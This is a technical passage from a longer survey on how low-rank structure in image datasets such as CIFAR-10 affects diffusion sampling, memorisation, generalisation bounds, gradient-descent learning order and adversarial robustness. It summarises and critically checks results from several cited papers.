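Low rank also affects how many steps a diffusion model needs. If the images lie in S, the ideal denoiser returns zero for z⊥, the part of the picture outside S. The velocity of z⊥ is then −z⊥/(1 − t), which moves it to zero in a straight line at constant speed. The simplest sampler follows the current velocity for a fixed time and then recomputes it, so it makes no error on this path, and even a single step from start to finish removes all the noise outside S. The number of directions outside S therefore doesn't affect the number of steps needed.

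Inside S, the paths are curved, so the number of steps affects the result. Along a direction where the images have a standard deviation of 1, pictures made with ten equal steps vary about 12% too little. With a hundred steps, they vary 1.3% too little.

Weak directions need more steps than strong ones. The last step returns the denoiser's estimate of the clean picture, and the denoiser shrinks any direction where the noise is stronger than the image. With n equal steps, the noise before the last step has a standard deviation of 1/(n − 1) relative to the image, so a Gaussian direction with λ below 1/(n − 1)² loses more than half of its energy. With 50 steps, this limit is about 0.0004, the average λ over the weakest 2,150 directions of CIFAR-10. The number of steps needed therefore depends on the spectrum rather than the number of pixels, and a sampler with too few steps loses fine detail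 first.

The number of training images needed also depends on the dimension of the data. Any r linearly independent images from a flat r-dimensional subspace determine it exactly, whatever d is. A linear denoiser must also learn how strongly the images vary along each direction. The factor (N − 1)/(N − r − 1) gives the resulting increase in error, which is small when N is a few times r.

Curved data are much harder. Koulakis and Seibold cite a theorem on locating a manifold in which the exponent also depends only on the manifold's own dimension, but once that dimension reaches 20 or 30, extra samples improve the estimate very slowly.

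### New pictures or copies

Removing the noise outside the subspace does not determine which image the model produces inside it. Zeno, Manor and colleagues (2025), in *When Diffusion Models Memorize*, follow the path of a diffusion model built from least-norm networks. They assume that one training image is at the origin and the others are at right angles to each other. The training images and all their sums are the corners of a box with one dimension per nonzero image. They prove that, once the noise is low, the path ends either at a corner or at some other point on the surface of the box. A corner may be a copy of a training image or a new image that is the sum of several.

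One test used 30 perpendicular training images in 30 dimensions. Of the paths from 500 random starting points, many ended near a training image, but a large share ended near sums of training images. More training images led to fewer copies. Training without a penalty on the weights removed the sums, so the paths ended only at training images or elsewhere on the surface.

They use the earlier theorem to connect this to real photographs. In their view, the denoiser first moves a noisy picture towards the subspace, where the images are nearly perpendicular if the subspace has enough dimensions. But the more concentrated the spectrum is, the less perpendicular the images are. Because 16 directions hold 72% of the variance of CIFAR-10, the typical inner product of two centred images is at least 18% of their average energy, compared with 1.8% for vectors spread evenly over 3,072 dimensions. Low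 rank therefore makes the first step plausible, but it also makes the box a less accurate model of the second step.

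## How does low rank help a classifier learn from limited data?

Low rank helps mainly by leaving a classifier fewer directions in which to overfit. Gradient descent fits the strong directions of the data first, and a penalty on the weights limits fitting along the weak ones, so a classifier with 3,072 inputs can behave as if it had about a hundred. Theories based on the dimension of the data also predict that classifiers need fewer examples to learn from lower-dimensional sets of images. Experiments mostly agree, but the theories require far more images than real networks need. Low rank can also make a network vulnerable to attack, because its weights hardly change during training in directions where the data barely vary, and an attacker can exploit the random initial values left there.

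### Covering a set of images

A simple classifier gives each new image the label of the nearest training image. This works if every new image has a training image within distance ε, and ε is small enough that the label rarely changes over that distance. Balls of radius ε around the training images must therefore cover the set of possible images. If that set has r dimensions, the number of balls needed grows as (1/ε)^r.

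For a worked comparison, take a cube with sides of length 1 and fill it with small cubes instead of balls:

| Dimensions r | Small cubes needed if each has side 0.1 | Side of each small cube if there are 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 10^10 | 0.34 |
| 26 | 10^26 | 0.66 |
| 230 | 10^230 | 0.95 |
| 3,072 | 10^3,072 | 0.996 |

CIFAR-10 has an ambient dimension of 3,072, a k99 of 230 and a neighbour estimate of 26. Going from 3,072 dimensions to 26 cuts the number of training images needed from 10^3,072 to 10^26, but nobody could collect even the smaller number. The last column shows how far apart 50,000 photographs would be in 26 dimensions.

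Thin directions don't increase the number of pieces needed to cover the data. A sheet 1 wide, 1 long and 0.01 thick needs 100 cubes of side 0.1, the same as a flat square. Approximately low-rank data therefore count as low-dimensional as long as ε is larger than their thickness in the weak directions. Curvature also adds little to the number. The pictures of the soft spot moving around a ring of pixels spread over many singular vectors, but they need only about 1/ε balls for small ε.

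### A bound without the number of pixels

Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, use a bound that Bahri and colleagues derived from this kind of argument. Suppose the images lie on an m-dimensional manifold and a network f fits all N training images exactly. Let F be the true labelling. Then the average loss on new images is at most of order

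K_L · max(K_f, K_F) · N^(−1/m)

K_f is the most that the network's output can change per unit of distance between images, K_F is the same quantity for the true label, and K_L is the same quantity for the loss. The proof is short:

1. The average distance from a new image x to its nearest training image x̂ shrinks as N^(−1/m).
2. The network is right at x̂, so f(x̂) = F(x̂).
3. Between x̂ and x, the output changes by at most K_f times the distance, and the true label by at most K_F times the distance. The network's error at x is therefore at most (K_f + K_F)‖x − x̂‖.
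4. The loss is at most K_L times that error.

The number of pixels does not appear in the bound, but the bound falls very slowly because it allows for errors between training images as large as the network's smoothness permits. With m = 26, ten times as many images lower it by only about 8%, while the error of a real CIFAR-10 classifier falls several-fold between 5,000 and 50,000 training images. Real networks must therefore use regularities that the proof leaves out, such as the fact that shifting a cat within an image does not change the image's label.

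Other bounds have the same form under weaker assumptions. *Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2019) proves error rates for deep networks that depend only on the Minkowski dimension, which is the exponent r in the covering count and is also defined for sets that are not manifolds. *The Exploration of Error Bounds in Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) replaces the number of pixels with the dimension of a manifold in a bound for classifiers. Like neural networks, classical methods that fit a line or polynomial to nearby data can adapt to an unknown manifold, according to *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026).

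*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026), a survey of such results, reports that the exponent in the error rate depends on the manifold's dimension, but the constant in front can still depend on the ambient dimension (here, the number of pixels), the manifold's volume, and how sharply it bends. For data that lie near a manifold but not exactly on it, the relevant case for photographs, nobody has yet completely removed the ambient dimension from the rate.

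### Which directions gradient descent learns first

The singular values have a more direct effect on training. Take the simplest model, which predicts a number for each image as w·x, and train w by gradient descent on the squared error with step size α. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025), in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, write the list of errors on the training images after t steps as

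r_t = (I − αK)^t r_0, where K = XXᵀ/N

The eigenvectors of K are the columns uᵢ of the singular value decomposition, and its eigenvalues are the λᵢ = σᵢ²/N used earlier for denoising. Each step of gradient descent therefore multiplies the part of the error along uᵢ by 1 − αλᵢ, so a fraction of about exp(−αλᵢt) remains after t steps. Gradient descent thus learns direction i at a rate proportional to σᵢ².

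The step size has to suit the strongest direction, because a step much larger than 1/λ₁ makes training unstable. For CIFAR-10 without centring, λ₁ is at least 78% of 883, or about 690. With α = 1/λ₁, the energy bands from earlier give these learning times:

| Directions | Average λᵢ | Steps to remove 63% of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 26–230 | 0.17 | 4,000 |
| 231–922 | 0.011 | 60,000 |
| 923–3,072 | 0.0004 | 1.7 million |

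Centring the data removes most of the energy in the first direction. If the strongest direction after centring holds about a quarter of the variance, as it does in the ImageNet crops, training can take steps about 15 times as large. The time needed to learn each direction then falls by the same factor, but the classifier still learns the directions in the same order.

Stopping training early therefore leaves the weak directions mostly unfitted. This protects against overfitting, since mislabelled images and other random quirks of the sample affect the fit in every direction. But it also discards any real class information in the weak directions, and CIFAR-10 has plenty of it there.

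The order in which a classifier learns directions depends on the training method. Muon replaces all the nonzero singular values of each update with 1, so a weak direction in the gradient gets as large a step as a strong one. Shen and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 1,000 MNIST digits, and Muon lowered the squared error faster than gradient descent did. The advantage grew when they replaced the ten digit labels with random labels from 100 classes. When they replaced the digits with Gaussian noise, Muon was slower. These tests measure how fast each method fits the training data, so they do not show whether learning the weak directions sooner helps or hurts on new images.

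### Effective dimension

A penalty on the weights holds back weak directions in the same way. Ridge regression chooses w to minimise the average squared error plus λ‖w‖², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Compared with the fit without a penalty, it multiplies the weight on direction i by λᵢ/(λᵢ + λ). The sum of these factors is the effective dimension:

d_eff(λ) = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + λ)

This is the same sum as for the Wiener filter, with λ in place of the noise variance. Stopping gradient descent after t steps has roughly the same effect as a penalty λ = 1/(αt).

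A lower effective dimension reduces overfitting because the model can fit less of the error in the labels. If these errors have variance τ², fitting them adds at most τ²·d_eff/N to the average prediction error. Without a penalty, d_eff is the full 3,072, so with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images the added error is 61% of τ². With λ = 0.25, d_eff is at most about 140, and the added error is at most 3% of τ².

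A dataset with the same total energy spread evenly over all directions would gain much less. Every λᵢ would be 0.29, the same penalty would leave an effective dimension of about 1,640, and the added error would be about 18% of τ². Reducing that error to 3% would require a penalty that shrinks every direction, including the useful ones, to less than a quarter of its fitted weight. When the spectrum falls quickly, the penalty can suppress thousands of directions while barely changing the strongest ones.

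Low rank helps only if the labels depend mostly on the directions with the most variation. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, study this condition for kernel ridge regression, which replaces the inner product between two images with a nonlinear function of it. Very wide neural networks behave like kernel methods under some training conditions, so comparing kernel methods with ordinary networks also shows what ordinary networks add.

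In their model, d₀ of the d directions carry the signal, and the labels depend only on these. The data vary r² times as much along each signal direction as along each of the others. They prove that learning a polynomial of degree ℓ takes a number of examples of order d_eff^ℓ, apart from logarithmic factors, where now

d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²)

This is a different definition from the sum above. It is within about a factor of two of the stable rank, which in this model is d₀ + (d − d₀)/r². With d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16, as in their simulations, the formula gives:

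| Variance ratio r² | Effective dimension | Examples to learn a quadratic rule (order of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1 million |
| 8 | 128 | 16,000 |
| 64 | 16 | 260 |

The kernel method learns from few examples only when the directions that determine the labels also have the most variance. Neural networks can do better. Ghorbani and colleagues prove that the number of hidden units a two-layer network needs depends on d₀ and not on r², because the network can point its weights at the signal directions. The proof shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it. In simulations with 4,096 hidden units, the trained networks had much lower error than the kernel method, although their error also rose somewhat as r² fell.

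The same contrast appears with images. On Fashion-MNIST, kernel methods and a two-layer network had similar accuracy. Ghorbani and colleagues then added noise to the high frequencies of both training and test images, which flattens the spectrum. Accuracy dropped quickly for the kernel methods and much more slowly for the network. They also replaced the low frequencies with Gaussian noise of matching mean and covariance, so that the labels depended only on the weak directions. The kernel methods again lost more accuracy than the network, on both Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

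The formula itself does not apply to photographs. The stable rank of uncentred CIFAR-10 is at most 1.28, which would imply that a few examples are enough to learn any polynomial rule. In the model, all the signal directions are equally strong and the other directions are irrelevant, and neither is true of CIFAR-10.

### The spectrum inside a trained network

Yang, Mao and Chaudhari (2022), in *Does the Data Induce Capacity Control in Deep Learning?*, studied how the data's spectrum affects deep networks. They call a spectrum "sloppy" if it drops sharply and the many remaining eigenvalues then spread evenly over an exponentially large range. Typical classification datasets have sloppy spectra, and networks trained on them inherit the pattern in their Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. A tiny Hessian eigenvalue means that some combination of weights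 can change a lot with little effect on the loss. Networks trained on unusual datasets without a sloppy spectrum did not have a sloppy Hessian and generalised poorly.

The number of weights that effectively matter depends on the data. For a two-layer MNIST network with about 800,000 weights, Yang and colleagues count about 2,500 Hessian eigenvalues above a threshold that depends on the number of training images. That is 0.3% of the number of weights. They use the same structure to prove an upper limit of 32% on the error rate on new digits for a version of the network with slightly randomised weights. The limit is loose, since such networks actually misclassify a few per cent of digits, but the classical approach of counting every weight gives an uninformative limit above 100%.

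One of their theorems bounds the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues by the total energy of the data times a factor that depends on the weights. This bound does not by itself favour low-rank data, since data with an even spectrum can have the same total energy. Another, more relevant theorem bounds the spectrum of each layer's block of the Fisher information matrix, a close relative of the Hessian, by the spectrum of the activity entering the layer.

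Mao and colleagues extend this work from finished networks to the whole course of training. They recorded the predictions of many networks, with 0.6 million to 50 million weights, at each stage of training on CIFAR-10 and mapped the distances between these predictions. Two dimensions account for 71% of the structure of these distances, and 50 dimensions account for 98%. Linear models trained on raw pixels followed similar paths, although they could not fit the data perfectly. This similarity suggests that the path of training depends more on the data than on the architecture.

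The proofs cover linear models and kernel machines, not deep networks. The main analysis covers linear regression and assumes fewer images than pixel values and eigenvalues that fall by a constant factor from each direction to the next. The full CIFAR-10 training set meets neither condition. On a logarithmic scale, its band averages fall more than twice as fast per direction in the first thousand directions as in the rest.

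### Random features for two subspaces

Xu and colleagues prove that low dimension also reduces the size of the network a classifier needs. Suppose two classes lie in two flat subspaces of dimension r that meet only at the origin. No linear classifier can separate them, because each subspace contains −x whenever it contains x, and a linear function gives these two points opposite signs. So they first pass x through a layer of D hidden units, each of which computes (w·x)² with a random Gaussian w that never changes. A linear classifier on these D numbers can then separate the two subspaces completely, with probability at least 1 − δ, if D is at least of order

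r³ · log(r/δ) / sin²θ

Here θ is the smallest angle between the subspaces. The ambient dimension d does not appear, because a hidden unit responds only to the part of w that lies in the subspaces, and the distribution of that part depends only on r and the angles.

The proof constructs a separating classifier by giving each unit a weight of +1 if its random vector w has a longer projection on the first subspace than on the second, and −1 otherwise. On average over the random w, the weighted sum of (w·x)² is then positive for points in the first subspace and negative for points in the second. The condition on D ensures that there are enough units for the sum to have the correct sign at every point except the origin.

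Xu and colleagues take r to be of the order of 10 for CIFAR-10, which gives a width of about 1,000, typical of real networks. But they count 60 to 120 directions for 99% of the norm of most CIFAR-10 classes, which is much closer to 100 than to 10. The cube in the formula magnifies the difference. For ten classes, they apply the theorem to each class against the other nine together, which replaces r with 9r:

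| Directions per class r | Two classes, r³ | Ten classes, (9r)³ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 729,000 |
| 60 | 216,000 | 157 million |
| 100 | 1 million | 729 million |
| 120 | 1.7 million | 1.3 billion |

The table leaves out the logarithm, the angle and an unspecified constant. Including the angle would increase the required width, since the classes of CIFAR-10 share most of their dominant directions. At an angle of 10 degrees, 1/sin²θ is 33, so even r = 10 does not give a realistic width for all ten classes. The theorem's width is sufficient but may not be necessary, and Xu and colleagues expect a better choice of classifier to tighten the bound.

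They trained a linear classifier on 10,000 raw images each from CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. With 2,048 to 4,096 random units, it fitted the training images almost perfectly on both datasets. They take this as support for the theorem and for its independence from d, since CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many pixel values as Fashion-MNIST images.

A counting argument explains the result equally well. By a standard result on linear classifiers, D generic features are enough to separate a randomly chosen tenth of about 4D points from the rest. With 4,096 features, that is about 16,000 points, so the classifier could have fitted these 10,000 images even if the labels were random and the images had no low-dimensional structure. The argument also predicts similar widths for the two datasets, because they had the same number of images and classes. Accuracy on new images would be a better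 test of whether low rank helps.

The theorem guarantees only that some classifier is right about every image from the subspaces. Xu and colleagues infer more, that any classifier that fits the training images will also be right about every new image from the same subspaces. A quadratic rule on an r-dimensional subspace has r(r + 1)/2 coefficients, which is 55 for r = 10 but 5,050 for r = 100. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, enough to determine 55 coefficients very well but not 5,050. In their synthetic test, with exact subspaces and 5,000 examples from each, the classifier did reach perfect accuracy on new points.

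### Experiments on dimension and sample size

Pope and colleagues tested whether a classifier needs fewer examples when its images have lower dimension. They used BigGAN to generate pictures of two dog breeds, basenjis and beagles, with 16, 32, 64 or 128 free inputs. For each setting, they trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on training sets of increasing size until it fitted each set completely, then measured its error on 1,700 other pictures. The network needed more examples to reach a given error when the pictures had more free inputs.

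Pope and colleagues then kept 128 free inputs and resized the images to widths from 16 to 256 pixels, which changes the ambient dimension d by a factor of 256. The learning curves barely changed. They conclude that generalisation depends on intrinsic dimension, not ambient dimension.

Resizing by copying pixels adds no information, so the second experiment shows that redundant pixels are harmless. It doesn't show that real fine detail would be harmless too. In the first experiment, extra free inputs raise the dimension, but they also make the pictures more varied, flatten their spectrum and probably make the boundary between the breeds more complicated. The experiment shows that these changes together make learning harder, but it doesn't isolate dimension as the cause.

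The relationship is less consistent with real images. Pope and colleagues drew five random pairs of classes from each of MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, shrank all the images to 32 × 32 pixels and repeated the test. Datasets with higher estimated dimension generally needed more examples, but some curves crossed when there were few examples, and SVHN and CIFAR-10 were closer than their estimates suggested. They also found a negative correlation between a dataset's estimated dimension and the best published accuracy on it. CIFAR-100 is an exception, because its estimated dimension is lower than CIFAR-10's but its best accuracy is 93.5%, compared with 99.4% for CIFAR-10. The two datasets have similar images and differ mainly in that CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes.

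The labels matter just as much in medical imaging. Konz and Mazurowski compared four collections of ordinary images with seven collections of X-ray, CT and MRI scans. They trained six convolutional networks on two-class problems, such as whether a breast scan shows cancer, with 500 to 1,750 training images. Within each group, the loss on new images rose with the estimated dimension of the training images, but at the same dimension and sample size, the networks did much worse on the medical images.

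Konz and Mazurowski's explanation is label sharpness, their estimate of K_F in the bound above. They take 1,000 images, find the two most similar ones with different labels, and compute 1 divided by the distance between them. The result is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ for medical images and 10⁻⁴ for ordinary ones, which means distances of about 4,000 and 10,000. These distances are too large for the 0 to 1 pixel scale they describe, so their code probably used 0 to 255. In that case, the closest pair with different labels differs by roughly 10 brightness levels per pixel value in the medical images and 26 in the ordinary ones.

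This is plausible, because a small tumour changes the label but little of the picture. But label sharpness, K_F, can explain only part of the gap. The logarithm of the bound is −(1/m) log N + log K_F plus a constant, so a higher K_F raises the whole curve without making the logarithm of the loss climb faster with dimension. Konz and Mazurowski found that it did climb faster for medical images, and they acknowledge that other factors may contribute. The estimate of K_F also depends on a single pair of images, so one mislabelled near-duplicate could change it a lot.

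Low-rank images can be hard to classify. Jadhav and colleagues report that chest X-rays need only 11 components per patch to capture 99% of the variance, but the sign of a disease may lie in the remaining 1%.

A further experiment tested whether a network can find a low-dimensional signal that noise hides. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Descent Robustly Learns the Intrinsic Dimension of Data*, used principal component analysis to reduce MNIST digits from two classes to rank 10, 20 or 30. They surrounded each digit with a 14-pixel border of random noise and trained a two-layer convolutional network. As the noise increased, the rank of the data rose steeply, but the rank of the network's filters stayed close to that of the clean digits. (They counted only singular values above a hundredth of the largest.)

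They report the same for CIFAR-10, but there they first passed the photographs through a ResNet-18, reduced its output vectors to rank 15, 20 or 25, and attached a vector of noise to each. The experiment therefore shows that filters can recover a low rank that the researchers imposed on another network's features, and it gives no evidence about the rank of photographs.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that the stable rank of the filters approaches the rank of the clean data. Their theorem requires the number of values per patch to be at least of order n⁴ for n training images, so a thousand images would need patches with around a trillion values. It also requires the noise to be orthogonal to the signal and confined to separate patches, which makes the noise easier to ignore than clutter behind an object.

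### Directions that training leaves alone

When the data do not use a direction, nothing in training corrects the weights there. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, work out the consequences for a network with m hidden units that sorts images into two classes:

N(x) = Σ uᵢ [wᵢ·x]₊

Training changes only the weights wᵢ, which start at random values. Each training step changes wᵢ by a weighted sum of training images. If all the images lie in a flat subspace P, every change lies in P as well, so the part of wᵢ perpendicular to P keeps its initial random value however long training lasts.

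An attacker can use these random leftover weights to change the network's output by adding a vector z outside P to an image, which does not move the image closer to any image of the other class. If the output is positive, the attacker makes z point along the leftover weights of the units with negative uᵢ and away from those of the units with positive uᵢ. The negative units then respond more strongly, the positive ones do not, and the output falls until it changes sign. The direction of z is the same for every image that the network puts in the same class.

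Suppose ℓ of the d input directions lie outside the data subspace P, and k of the m hidden units are active for an image. Melamed and colleagues prove that the output's sensitivity to changes outside P is at least √(kℓ/2md). If half of the units are active and 90% of the directions are unused, this is about 0.47. The bound grows as P shrinks, so the low rank that helps generalisation also makes it easier to attack the classifier with changes outside P.

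Their theorem that a successful z exists has large constants. It requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d), which limits the network to about 8 hidden units for images of CIFAR-10's size and about 200 for colour images 224 pixels wide. The theorem's upper bound on the length of z is small compared with the image's length only for large images. If a quarter of the units are both active and opposed to the current label, the bound is about 45 times the network's output, while an image of CIFAR-10's size with pixel values around 1 has a length of 55.

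Starting from smaller random weights shrinks the leftover parts of the weights outside P. So does adding an L2 penalty, which pulls every wᵢ slightly towards zero at each step. Inside P the data counteract this pull, but outside P nothing does, so the leftovers decay. Melamed and colleagues prove that both methods make the network more robust to changes outside P, and their experiments suggest the same for deeper networks. The least-norm denoiser of Zeno and colleagues has no weights outside the subspace for the same reason.

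CIFAR-10 photographs vary at least a little in every direction, so training changes the weights in every direction, but at very different speeds. A typical run of 200 passes in batches of 128 takes about 78,000 steps. By the linear calculation above, that many steps remove only about half of the error in the weakest 2,150 directions if the images are centred, and less than 5% if they are not. Initial random values should therefore remain in part of the network even though the data matrix has full rank.

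A network can be fragile in weak directions because training never corrected its random weights there, or because it learned faint patterns that do help to identify objects, as the CIFAR-10 networks of Prach and Lampert did. An L2 penalty removes the random weights with almost no loss of accuracy, but removing the faint patterns lowers accuracy.
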